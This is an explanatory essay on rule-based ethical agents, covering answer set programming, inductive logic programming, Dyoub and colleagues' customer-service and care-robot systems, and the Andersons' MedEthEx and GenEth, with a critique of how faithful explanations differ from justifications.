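# Explanation and justification in rule-based ethical agents

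## What these agents are, and what an explanation has to do

A rule-based ethical agent is a computer program that reaches ethical verdicts by applying explicit rules. It checks a description of an act or a message against its rules and outputs a verdict such as "unethical" or "action A is preferable to action B". Either people write the rules by hand or a learning program extracts them from cases that people have judged. These agents belong to machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines able to work out which action is ethical. Researchers have designed them for customer service, medical advice and the care of old people. Their main attraction is that they can print reasons along with the verdict.

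*Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an online shop's chat assistant. A customer asks for a product to lose weight, and the assistant recommends one, claiming that it is a healthy way to do so. The ethical agent marks this answer unethical because the assistant offers no scientific certificate for its health claim.

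An explanation is an account of how the program reached its verdict, such as why it output "unethical". A justification gives considerations that show the verdict to be right or at least acceptable. It would address, for example, whether the lack of a certificate is a good reason to condemn the answer being judged. Accountability concerns who has to answer for a wrong verdict and put it right. It is an arrangement among identifiable people, so it can't be found in any sentence that a program prints.

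An agent can explain a verdict without justifying it. Suppose the shop had trained its agent to mark as unethical any answer that mentions a rival's cheaper product. The printed reason would explain the verdict perfectly, since the program did reach it that way, but it would provide no justification and would not name the manager who approved the rule. A verdict can also be justifiable when the program gives no explanation. An opaque program might correctly flag the weight-loss answer and print no reason. Any pharmacist could justify the verdict, but nobody could tell whether the program had relied on the pharmacist's reasons or on the length of the message.

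### Which machines count as ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines by how ethics enters into what they do. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine designed to pay out the right amount of money. Explicit ethical agents have general principles or rules of conduct and adjust them to fit the situation. In Moor's words, they act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Full ethical agents, with normal adult humans as the model, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things).

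Rule-based ethical agents are attempts to build the explicit kind, though Moor allowed that a machine might also acquire ethical insight through the training of a neural network. In 2009 he thought a sophisticated explicit agent was still science fiction, and a program with one rule about certificates is not sophisticated. It is explicit in the thin sense that its ethical rule is a separate item in the program that a person can point to. *ApplE* (2025), which presents a formal vocabulary of applied ethics and hand-written rules for judging actions, claims Moor's label on much the same grounds.

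Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, think this is too generous. In their view, a machine that calculates which action has the best total from a table of numbers for the possible outcomes is no more an explicit utilitarian than a pocket calculator is. They also object that Moor's distinction depends on a machine's internal reasoning, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Their own test for explicit agency requires that observers have a theory of which actions are ethical that predicts the machine's behaviour better than any rival theory, but that they still cannot guarantee the machine will always comply. If people can fully predict and control the decisions, the machine is an implicit agent. The certificate checker is implicit on that test, because anyone with the rule and the facts can work out its verdict in advance.

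How we classify these agents affects accountability. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, and ordinary product liability applies. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues extend this to every machine that people expect to behave ethically by design. They treat a failure as evidence of a defect and assign any blame to humans. Where good behaviour depends on the machine's own reasoning, a bad outcome no longer proves a defect, and they consider current tort law inadequate. So it is easier to hold people responsible for a program that mechanically applies a fixed set of rules, because the program has little agency. A program that keeps learning new rules from its conversations loses some of that advantage, since nobody can list its future verdicts in advance.

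Moor also proposed a way to test such machines. He thought that asking a robot to justify its decisions would be more credible than comparing them with human ones, because humans disagree so often about ethics. If its justifications were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would establish its competence in that area. Persuasiveness is a loose standard, since a bad reason can persuade, but the test does judge the robot by its justifications. Moor treated competence as separate from whether the robot should decide at all. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, and she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself.

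### Rules from a theory and rules from cases

Researchers can derive an agent's rules top-down, from an ethical theory, or bottom-up, from particular cases. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) reviews examples of both. One top-down project concerned robots in a hospital with two patients, one on life support and the other in need of very costly pain medication. Its designers wrote several candidate ethical codes in formal logic. The harshest code called for ending the first patient's life support to provide organs for five other people, and delaying the second patient's medication to save money; the most benevolent called for neither. An interactive theorem prover, which constructs and checks formal proofs with guidance from a person, then helped to determine which code should govern the robots. The prover's work was rigorous, but it depended on people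 having already specified which outcomes are morally better, and that judgment is the most likely source of disagreement.

Companies' codes of conduct call for honesty, confidentiality and fidelity. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) point out that such principles contain "open textured" terms, whose boundaries are unsettled and whose meaning can shift with the context. No intermediate rules connect "be honest" to, for example, a sentence about a slimming product. Experts could not write such rules for every situation in advance, and philosophers do not agree on a theory from which to derive them. The researchers therefore use a program to learn the intermediate rules from cases that competent judges have labelled. The agent starts with a few hand-written rules, including one that says incorrect information is unethical, and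 learns the rest.

Such mixtures are still appearing. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds a reasoning module to an agent that learns by trial and reward. The module uses rules to derive moral obligations from morally relevant facts, and a priority order to resolve conflicts between them. Dyoub and Lisi (2026), in *Towards Practical Ethics for AI*, propose a framework that derives practical ethical rules from experience, with case studies from medicine.

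How a rule can be justified depends on where it came from. A designer who based the rule on a theory can point to the theory, which a critic can then attack. If a program learned the rule from cases, the program's maker can point only to the cases and the people who judged them. That may be a good justification, but its strength depends on who those people were.

### How to read a rule

The shop assistant's rule looks like this:

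`unethical(A) ← answer(A), claim(A), not verifiedcertificate(A).`

The language is answer set programming (ASP). The head, to the left of the arrow, is the conclusion, and the body, to the right, is a list of conditions with commas for "and". A rule with no body is a fact. The variable A stands for any answer the assistant might give. *answer*, *claim* and *verifiedcertificate* are predicates, which name properties and relations.

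In ordinary speech, "not certified" means that there is no certificate, but in ASP it means that nothing in the program establishes one. The program then treats the statement as false, which logicians call negation as failure. If a certificate exists but nobody entered it, the program will still derive "unethical". The printed reason, that there is no verified certificate, will be false even though it correctly reports the computation.

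Negation as failure also lets ASP express default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. In ASP, unlike in classical logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion. Adding the certificate as a fact removes the verdict "unethical". Dyoub and her co-authors chose ASP for this reason, since ethical rules generally have exceptions. For example, lying is wrong, but most people would make an exception for lying to a murderer.

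A standard example from Law, Russo and Broda, in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2019), shows how a program of such rules produces results:

```
bird(X) ← penguin(X).
bird(X) ← sparrow(X).
penguin(b1).
sparrow(b2).
flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The program describes two animals, a penguin b1 and a sparrow b2. Its solutions are called answer sets. For simple rules like these, we test whether a proposed set of facts is an answer set by first writing out the rules for each named animal. We then remove every rule whose body contains "not" in front of a fact in the proposed set, and delete the "not" conditions from the rules that remain. The proposed set is an answer set if exactly the same facts follow from the resulting rules.

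In one proposed set, b1 is a penguin, b2 is a sparrow, both are birds, and b2 flies. The test removes the flying rule for b1, because that rule contains "not penguin(b1)" and penguin(b1) is in the set. It drops the "not" condition from the flying rule for b2, leaving "b2 flies if b2 is a bird". The remaining rules produce exactly the proposed set, so the set passes. If "b1 flies" were added, the set would fail, because no remaining rule produces that fact. The test guarantees that every fact in an answer set has a derivation, which makes it possible to read reasons off the output. Some programs have no answer sets and others have several, so a conclusion may hold in one answer set and not in another.

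### Learning a rule from judged cases

Inductive logic programming, or ILP, is the kind of machine learning that produces such rules. The learner receives background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. It has to find a hypothesis H, itself a set of rules, that meets two conditions:

- for every e in E⁺, B ∪ H ⊨ e
- for every e in E⁻, B ∪ H ⊭ e

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The background knowledge and the learned rules must together entail every positive example and no negative one. The learner's designers limit which rules it searches by specifying which predicates may appear in the head and in the body. This restriction is called language bias.

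The first four lines of the bird program can serve as background knowledge. The positive example is that b2 flies, and the negative example is that b1, the penguin, flies. An empty hypothesis fails because it does not imply that b2 flies. "Birds fly" fails because it implies that b1 flies too. "Birds fly unless they are penguins", the answer Law and colleagues give, fits both examples. The shop assistant's learning problem is the same, with sales answers in place of birds and "unethical" in place of "flies".

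In the bird example, the rule "sparrows fly" fits both examples just as well and is shorter, but Law and colleagues' list of permitted rules does not include it. If it did, a learner that looked for the shortest fit would return that rule, and the program would explain that b2 flies because it is a sparrow. The two rules give the same answer for every animal in the examples but different answers for an eagle. The reason an agent prints therefore depends on both the judged cases and the list of possible rules that somebody wrote beforehand. When there are few cases, as is usual in ethics, the list has a large influence on that reason.

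The definition above also assumes that every label is correct. Law and colleagues note that real examples are likely to contain errors, so practical learners weigh the number of examples a hypothesis covers against its complexity. Such a learner can choose a simpler rule that leaves some human judgments unexplained. Someone then has to decide whether a judgment that contradicts the rule was a mistake or an exception the rule should have covered.

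### Duties that can lose

Several early learning systems took their ethics from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued that no single principle, such as maximising pleasure, captures morality. Instead, people have a number of prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and each is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should keep the appointment, but may break it to help the victims of an accident. Ross gave no fixed ranking for settling all such conflicts, and learning from cases can fill this gap. Dyoub and colleagues describe three systems that take this approach: W.D.; MedEthEx, for medical dilemmas; and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication. All three learn a relation *supersedes(A1, A2)*, which means that action A1 is preferable to action A2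 in the dilemma at hand. A prima facie duty resembles a default rule, except that it keeps some force when it is overridden. When an exception blocks a default rule, the program simply doesn't draw the conclusion, but in Ross's theory the person who broke the promise still owes the friend something. An explanation that gave only the winning duty would leave this out.

### Who needs the explanation

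Dyoub and colleagues mention a bank customer whose credit application was rejected, and a doctor who recommends surgery based on a program's prediction. An explanation for the customer only has to tell her, in words she understands, which facts about her counted against her, so that she can correct or dispute them. The doctor also needs the program's reasons to be good medical reasons, because she has to defend the recommendation in court as her own if the patient sues for negligence.

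A developer mainly wants to find faults, and these may lie outside the rules. The shop system first has to translate ordinary sentences into predicates. If it misreads a joke as a health claim, it will apply the rule correctly to a false fact, and the developer has to trace the verdict back past the rule to the translation.

Regulators need to know how the agent behaves across all the cases it will meet and who approved its rules, so a single printed reason is of little use to them. What they can demand also depends on the kind of agent. For an implicit agent, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue, verification can guarantee that certain behaviour will never occur. For an explicit agent, the most anyone can guarantee is that it will always take certain considerations into account.

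The line about the missing certificate is much more useful to some of these readers than to others. The shop's staff learn exactly what to do, which is to supply a certificate or drop the claim, and a developer gets a place to start. A regulator would still want to know what counts as "verified", who decided that a certificate is enough to make a health claim acceptable, and how many false claims get through.

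### The claim that these agents are transparent by design

Dyoub and colleagues call their agents "transparent by design" and contrast them with black-box models, whose workings people cannot inspect. A common way to explain a black-box model's verdict is post hoc, using a second model that approximates the first. Such an explanation may be wrong about what the first model computed. A logic-based agent needs no second model, because the answer set that contains its verdict also contains the facts that led to it. Its explanation is therefore faithful, meaning that it matches what the system actually computed. Dyoub and colleagues add that transparency leads to trust and accountability, and that ILP supports both explainability and accountability.

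Other groups share at least the first part of this view. Law and colleagues write that learned rules are easy to put into plain English and explain to a user. *Introduction to Logic-based Machine Learning*, the manual for the widely known ILP system ILASP, describes the learned knowledge as "compact and explainable" and connects this to European data protection law. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues use ILP to explain the decisions of agents that learn by reward.

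The weakest step in the argument is the one from transparency to accountability. Dyoub and colleagues argue that without transparency it becomes very difficult to understand who is responsible when a machine misbehaves. That is plausible, but it shows that transparency is necessary for accountability, not that it is sufficient. A shop could publish every rule its agent uses while nobody there had any duty to correct a bad one.

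The paper also conflates the cause of a verdict with the justification for it, and the shop system prints its reason under the heading "Justification". The facts in the answer set explain the output, but whether they justify it depends on whether the rule is a good one, which the program cannot check. Dyoub and colleagues seem to recognise the problem, because they also want competent judges or ethicists to set the rules, or to approve program-generated ones by consensus. Readable rules would make that job much easier, but somebody still has to appoint the ethicists and give them the power to remove a rule.

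## A demonstration: learning when a sales answer is unethical

The shop assistant's rule about certificates came from a training exercise that Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi developed in several papers between 2019 and 2021. The exercise is small enough that we can follow it case by case and work out, at each step, what reason the program would have printed and how good it was.

### Why a company's code is too abstract to apply

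In 2019, Dyoub and colleagues started from the problem of how managers can judge whether customer-service employees follow the company's code of conduct. One code they quote promises, "We shall ensure all correspondence is easy to understand, professional and accurate." A manager reading a transcript cannot deduce from this whether an employee complied, because the code doesn't define "professional" or specify how easy to understand the correspondence must be. The same code lets staff share a customer's details on a "need-to-know" basis with those responsible for resolving the matter, but somebody still has to decide who those people are.

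One of the researchers' own cases shows how much the person who fills these gaps has to decide. A customer asks about a slightly cheaper product from a competitor, and the employee replies that the competitor uses substandard materials. Dyoub and colleagues assume this is true but still label the answer unethical, because it is unprofessional to speak badly of competitors. From this case and some accompanying examples, their program learned that giving bad information about a competitor is unethical, whether or not the information is true. A customer who was about to buy the shoddy product would probably want the information and might think it unethical to withhold it. The word "honesty" in a company's code doesn't resolve that disagreement, so in this system the person who labels the case decides.

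### How the learner builds and repairs a rule

During training, a person enters requests and responses like those in a customer chat and labels each response with a verdict. In the 2020 paper, Dyoub and colleagues label the slimming-product answer "unethical" and a version that mentions a verified certificate "ethical". A rule can use only two conditions, whether the answer makes a claim and whether it has a verified certificate. The assistant also gives a price, but price is not a permitted condition, so the training could not have produced a rule about it.

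The learning program, ILED, was introduced in *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2014). It was designed to recognise events from streams of data, such as two people walking together or fighting in a video of a public space. Dyoub and colleagues had first used an older learner, XHAIL, which must relearn its rules from the whole set of cases whenever a new case arrives. They switched to ILED because they wanted a program that could handle many conversations and changes in ethical standards over time.

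ILED receives its cases in batches called windows. When it reaches its first unethical answer, it builds a rule that concludes this answer is unethical and has as its body every permitted condition that is true of the answer. This very specific rule is called a kernel clause. ILED then replaces the answer's name with a variable and deletes as many conditions as it can without getting a verdict wrong.

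ILED keeps the kernel clause in a structure called a support set. If a later case shows that the shortened rule covers too much, the program can restore a deleted condition from the kernel clause. If the rules cover too little, it can remove a condition or add another rule. Each revision has to fit all the earlier cases as well as the new one. Katzouris and colleagues designed the support set so that a revision takes at most one pass through the earlier cases.

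### Five cases and three rules

Dyoub and colleagues published their five-window run in volume 2710 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings. Each window contains one answer.

| Window | Subject of the answer | Makes a claim? | Verified certificate? | Trainer's verdict | An answer is now unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hair removal, product 3 | Yes | No | Unethical | it is an answer |
| 2 | Weight loss, product 1 | Yes | No | Unethical | (no change) |
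| 3 | Weight loss, product 2 | No | Yes | Not unethical | it has no verified certificate |
| 4 | Weight loss, product 4 | Yes | Yes | Not unethical | (no change) |
| 5 | Hair removal, product 5 | No | No | Not unethical | it has no verified certificate and makes a claim |

With only one case to fit, ILED can delete the claim and the missing certificate from the kernel clause and still get the verdict right. That leaves the rule that every answer is unethical. If the program had printed a reason at this point, it would have been "unethical because it is an answer". This explanation is faithful, since the program checked only whether the text was an answer, but it doesn't justify the verdict. The employee who wrote the answer would learn only that she should not have answered. Yet the rule also gives the right verdict in the second window, so the program had judged both cases correctly.

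The third answer has a certificate, and the trainer accepts it. The rule wrongly covers this case, so ILED restores the certificate condition, although the condition about the claim would have excluded the case equally well. The reason would now be "unethical because it has no verified certificate". This is closer to what a person might say, but as a general standard it would also make it unethical to tell a customer when the shop opens. The fourth case fits the rule, so ILED leaves the rule unchanged.

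The fifth answer has no certificate and makes no claim that would need one. Since the trainer accepts it, ILED restores the condition about the claim and arrives at its final rule:

`unethical(X1) ← answer(X1), notverifiedcertificate(X1), claim(X1).`

The program can now explain that an answer is unethical because it makes a claim without a verified certificate. A company could defend this rule to a customer or a regulator by arguing that buyers cannot check health claims themselves, so sellers should have evidence before making them. The program does not contain this argument. Its explanations were as faithful after the first window as after the fifth, and it learned a rule that people can defend only because of the trainer's verdicts.

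Once the first case and the list of permitted conditions were in the program, ILED could only keep or drop each of two conditions, which gave it four possible rules. The final rule is the kernel clause of the first case with both deleted conditions restored. Dyoub and colleagues had already written the same rule by hand earlier in the paper. Their run therefore demonstrates that ILED can recover a rule its users already know, which is a weaker result than finding a good rule nobody had thought of.

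The learned rule also depends on how the trainer describes each case. The first and fifth answers both carry the label "healthy way to remove hair", but the facts record a claim only for the first, and Dyoub and colleagues do not explain the difference. The background knowledge derives "no verified certificate" only for answers that make a claim, so by that definition the third window's rule would not have classed the fifth answer as unethical. ILED had to revise the rule only because the fifth case includes "no verified certificate" as a separate fact.

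### From the answer set to the printed reason

After training, the agent combines the learned rule with the facts of a new case, and a solver computes the answer set. For the slimming product, Dyoub and colleagues give an answer set of four facts: the sentence is an answer, it makes a claim, it has no verified certificate, and it is unethical. Ordinarily a "not" condition leaves no trace in an answer set. The researchers add a rule that turns the absence of a certificate into an explicit negative fact, with a minus sign for "it is false that":

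`−verifiedcertificate(A) ← answer(A), not verifiedcertificate(A).`

The interface then displays the result, "unethical answer", and a justification that begins "because you claim healthy way to loose [sic] weight productX, and no verified certificate". The same computation produces the verdict and the reason, which is an achievement even for a system this small.

Dyoub and colleagues also claim that the explanation needs no further processing, because the other facts in the answer set are the cause of the verdict. This is true of their four facts. But their translation of the same conversation includes the price too. If a program received that fact, its answer set would contain it, even though the price would play no part in the verdict. An answer set does not record which facts a rule used, so a larger system would have to trace the derivation or select the relevant facts in some other way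 before printing them.

The program has much weaker grounds for approving an answer. Another rule makes every answer ethical unless the program can derive that it is unethical. An agent whose only rules about unethical answers covered certificates and incorrect information would therefore approve an insult, and the only accurate reason it could print is that none of those rules applied.

### Fear and false beliefs

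An earlier run, in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), deals with manipulation. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi first state in plain English what they want the chatbot to learn. They write that appealing to emotions is an effective way to reach customers, but that it is unethical to intentionally evoke feelings such as rage, fear or sadness to manipulate them. They also call it unethical to spread the false belief that only a certain product can save the customer, which reads most naturally as a separate wrong.

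The first two of their six cases produce a rule against answers that lack supporting evidence. In the third, the answer is "without our product you become fat". The facts record that it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer's verdict is "unethical". The fourth answer exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. ILED now has a second rule, under which an answer that spreads a false belief is unethical. The fifth answer does neither of these things and passes. The sixth does both, and the trainer labels it unethical. After it, the second rule reads:

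`unethical(X1) ← answer(X1), spreadFalseBelief(X1), exploitEmotions(X1).`

This rule now covers only answers that both frighten the customer and spread a false belief. It would miss a salesperson who deliberately terrified a customer with true statistics about obesity, although the researchers condemn this kind of manipulation in their own statement. It would also miss a false belief spread in a calm tone, though the agent's hand-written rule against incorrect information might still catch that if someone had recorded the belief as incorrect.

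The gap about fear comes from the trainer's verdict on the fourth case. Dyoub and colleagues may have had in mind an ordinary appeal to feelings there, which they allow. But the predicate is called *exploitEmotions*, and the program has no other predicate to distinguish a cheerful advertisement from a threat.

The gap about calm falsehoods is harder to explain. The rule that ILED had after the fourth window already gave the right verdict on the sixth case, so it needed no revision. ILED adds a condition when a rule wrongly covers an acceptable answer, and none of the six cases has an acceptable answer that spreads a false belief. The final rule is therefore narrower than its examples require, probably because the published table contains an error or lacks a case.

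A customer could not discover this problem from the explanations. For "without our product you become fat", the agent could report that the answer exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, which sounds like a good reason. The harm comes from the unethical answers that the agent allows. Somebody who compares the rule itself with the sentence about fear can find the problem quickly, and this seems a better argument for readable rules than any that the researchers offer. Readable rules help an auditor with access to the program much more than a person who receives one printed reason.

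### A monitor for live chats

Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built the approach into a prototype that uses several software agents to monitor chats between customers and an employee or a chatbot. One agent extracts the answer from the chat, another translates it into facts, and a third evaluates it. A monitoring agent then reports any violation, which in their example goes to the employee or chatbot that gave the answer. The translator can handle only simple sentences.

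In the scenario, a customer asks about the features of product X and is told that it is environmentally friendly. The system's background facts classify this phrase as a sensitive slogan, and under a learned rule, an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant. Since the program has no information about whether the slogan is relevant to this conversation, it assumes that it is not and returns "unethical". But the customer asked about features, and being environmentally friendly looks like one, so the slogan may be relevant.

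Dyoub and colleagues had learned the same rule with XHAIL in 2019, from five examples, in less than two seconds on a laptop. Only one example has any content, and the other four have placeholder names such as "xxx" and "yyy", with facts and a verdict attached.

The monitor handles unfamiliar cases better than the 2020 program does. If no rule yields a verdict, it gives none and refers the case to a human supervisor, who labels it ethical or unethical and supplies the information ILED needs to learn a rule. The system then evaluates the case again. This comes closer to accountability, since an identifiable person makes the new judgment. But the supervisor would also have to inspect the resulting rule, because one labelled case in the 2020 run was enough to produce a rule against all answers. Dyoub and colleagues describe no way for a customer or employee to contest the rule later.

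The researchers had tested the prototype with "a very small set of examples" and had set up a web application to collect more. People still had to write the list of permitted conditions by hand. The researchers are confident they could prove that the system follows a specification of moral customer service, once somebody provides one.

### A care robot with a teacher

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) moves the method to a home for old people, where a robot called Hal refers new situations to a human teacher called Robin. It uses XHAIL again to learn the rules. In the first story, a resident named Carla asks Hal to take insulin from another resident, Dave. Robin points out that Dave may be diabetic, in which case taking his insulin would harm him. From six labelled cases, the program learns that taking insulin from someone is unethical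 unless that person is known not to be diabetic.

This rule is cautious, because here a missing fact leads to a refusal. It is also strange, because it ignores whether Dave agrees to give up his insulin and whether Carla will die without it. The learner could not have included either, because the conditions it was allowed to use cover only whether a person is known not to be diabetic. Hal could explain a refusal to Carla faithfully, and she could still object that the explanation ignores the most important fact about her.

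The second story is set during the Covid pandemic. From another six labelled cases, the program learns that it is unethical for a Covid-positive resident to go out. In one of the cases, a positive resident stays in, so the rule needs both conditions. Later a resident, Sara, who tested positive two days earlier and has no symptoms, asks for help to get to the gym. Hal refuses and explains why. Of all the explanations in this line of work, this one would probably be the most useful to the person affected, because Sara could ask for a new test. Strictly, though, the rule requires her to be positive at the time of the outing, and the published background knowledge includes nothing for inferring that from a test taken two days earlier.

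### When the labels conflict

These systems all rely on trainers whose verdicts agree. ILED looks for rules that fit every example, so it fails if two people give opposite verdicts on the same case. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) presents an incremental learner that tolerates such conflicts and tries it on a proposed mental-health chatbot for teenagers.

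The ethical test uses one sentence, in which a teenager says they are very sad and want to die. Several people suggest how the chatbot should respond. Some suggest restraint (trying to hold the teenager back), while others, including deliberately malicious ones, suggest encouragement. For each candidate rule, the learner counts the examples that support it and subtracts those that conflict with it. It keeps the rule with the higher score, which here is that the chatbot should choose restraint if the user wants to die.

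Wang and colleagues then compare this rule with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. They conclude that the rule satisfies this law and is therefore ethical. But the learner reached the rule by counting. If most of the suggestions had been malicious, the same procedure would have kept the opposite rule, and the chatbot could have explained its encouragement just as faithfully. The justification comes from the researchers' own comparison with Asimov's law. They acknowledge that such rules tend to reflect what most people agree on, and they suggest separate sets of rules for regions with different ethical standards.

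The paper also reports performance figures, all from a task unrelated to ethics. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from a collection of annotated videos and mislabelled a small share of them. They trained the learner on 90 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest. With 0.1 per cent of the labels wrong, the F1 score on the test was 0.933. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds) on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.732 with 0.2 per cent of the labels wrong and to 0.664 with 1 per cent. They report that two simpler repairs to ILED did much worse. One discards any window that contains a conflict, and the other stops learning after a set number of conflicts.

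In a task that involves grouping the words of a sentence into phrases, the new learner averaged 0.748 over five data sets, against 0.733 for a rival system, INSPIRE. It scored 0.85 at recognising when people in videos meet, behind the established learner FastLAS and ahead of two others, ILASP3 and OLED. That ranking is uncertain because the researchers took the rivals' scores from earlier publications and left out some of their own test results where they considered the data inconsistent. The figures are evidence that the learner can cope with some bad labels. They don't measure whether it gives teenagers good advice, and the only evidence on that is the one sentence.

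### No tests of the explanations on users

The evidence for all these systems comes from small sets of handmade examples, and the researchers usually knew in advance which rule they wanted. These examples show that a program can produce a verdict and its reasons in one computation, but they don't give an error rate for real conversations. Dyoub and colleagues leave a trial in a real chat to future work in both 2019 papers.

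Dyoub and colleagues make much broader claims about explanations. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, they argue that verified ethical behaviour is not enough for justified trust and that a machine must also be able to explain its decisions. In 2020 they also cited a right to explanation in European data protection law as part of the case for such systems. Yet none of the papers on the chatbots, the monitor or the care robot reports testing the explanations on users. The researchers did not ask customers whether they understood the line about the missing certificate, or check whether employees given a reason could tell a sound verdict from a mistaken one.

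## A comparison with ethicists: principles traced back to agreed cases

In the shop and care-robot systems, most of the verdicts came from the researchers. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted learned rules to be better justified. Their programs learn from cases in which ethicists agree about the right action, so a program can support its verdict with those cases as well as with the rule. The Andersons also gave a small group of ethicists the same questions as their program and compared the answers.

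### From moral arithmetic to medical duties

The project's website, Machine Ethics, dates its first program, Jeremy, to 2004. Jeremy applied a simple form of utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure, minus displeasure, for everyone affected. The user estimated how pleasant each action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). For each action, Jeremy multiplied each person's two numbers and added up the products, then recommended the action with the highest total. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they moved on from this theory because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions.

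They turned to Ross's prima facie duties but did not want to leave conflicts between duties to intuition, as Ross had, because people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing. Instead, they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed going back and forth between principles and judgments about particular cases, using each to correct the other. In their version, a learning program extracts the principle from the cases, and people then test it on new ones.

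Their medical adviser, MedEthEx, deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The health worker has duties to prevent harm, improve the patient's quality of life and respect the patient's autonomy. Refusing may risk no harm, some harm or severe harm, and the patient may lose no benefit, some benefit or a great deal of benefit. The decision may or may not be fully autonomous, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

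Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept this.
- A patient has heard false rumours about a drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus. The worker should accept this too, because so little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is free of it and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The worker should try again.
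- A patient refuses safe, simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, and his doctor thinks the refusal stems from depression. The worker should try again.

MedEthEx learned that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and it either risks any harm or deprives the patient of a great deal of benefit. Under this rule, the worker accepts the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and challenges it in the other seven.

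A doctor could state this rule to a patient's family and defend it. Anderson and colleagues also take it as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, but their evidence for that is slim. Of the four patients in the training examples, only the one with cancer made a refusal that was less than fully autonomous and risked harm, and he also lost some benefit by refusing. A rule that required both harm and lost benefit would have fitted the four examples equally well. The program left out the lost-benefit condition because it constrains as few duties as it can, a bias that Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

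### How GenEth represents a dilemma

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a more general program of that name. MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties, but GenEth builds up the list in a dialogue with an ethicist. It uses the following concepts:

- A **feature** is something about an action that matters ethically, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number gives its degree, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent.
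- A **duty** is an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature. An action can satisfy a duty (a positive number) or violate it (a negative number).
- A **duty differential**, written Δd, is one action's score on a duty minus the other action's score.
- A **clause** sets a lower bound for each duty differential. The first action passes the clause if every differential reaches its bound.
- A **principle** is a list of clauses. The first action is ethically preferable to the second if it passes at least one of them.

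With n duties and m clauses, the principle looks like this:

```
p(a1, a2) ← (Δd1 ≥ v1,1 ∧ … ∧ Δdn ≥ vn,1)
            ∨ … ∨
            (Δd1 ≥ v1,m ∧ … ∧ Δdn ≥ vn,m)
```

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and each v is a lower bound. A bound equal to the differential's minimum imposes no condition, so we can leave it out. Anderson and Anderson argue that a simpler design, which gives each duty a fixed weight and adds up the scores, cannot capture the relationships between duties.

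### Two driving cases by hand

Their worked example is a car that can take over from its driver. When the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, the car has to either take control or leave the driver in charge. The ethicist begins with three duties: to prevent collisions, to stay in lane and to respect the driver's autonomy.

In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on the three duties, and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1). Leaving the driver in charge is the right action, so GenEth subtracts the first set of scores from the second to get a positive example, (0, 0, 2). It gets a negative example, (0, 0, −2), by swapping the actions.

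GenEth starts with the clause (−2, −2, −2). Every pair of actions satisfies it, so every action counts as preferable to every other. The program then raises the bounds until the negative example fails. It only has to raise the autonomy bound to −1, because the negative example has −2 for autonomy and the positive example has 2. One action is then preferable to another unless it respects the driver's autonomy two degrees less.

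In case 2, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1), leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1), and taking control is right. The positive example is (0, 2, −2) and the negative example is (0, −2, 2). The existing clause gets both wrong, since it looks only at autonomy. Raising its bound for staying in lane to −1 excludes the negative example but still leaves out the positive one, so GenEth adds another clause. This one needs a lane bound of 1. The two negative examples have lane differentials of 0 and −2 and fail, while the new positive example has 2 and passes. The principle is now:

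`(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1`

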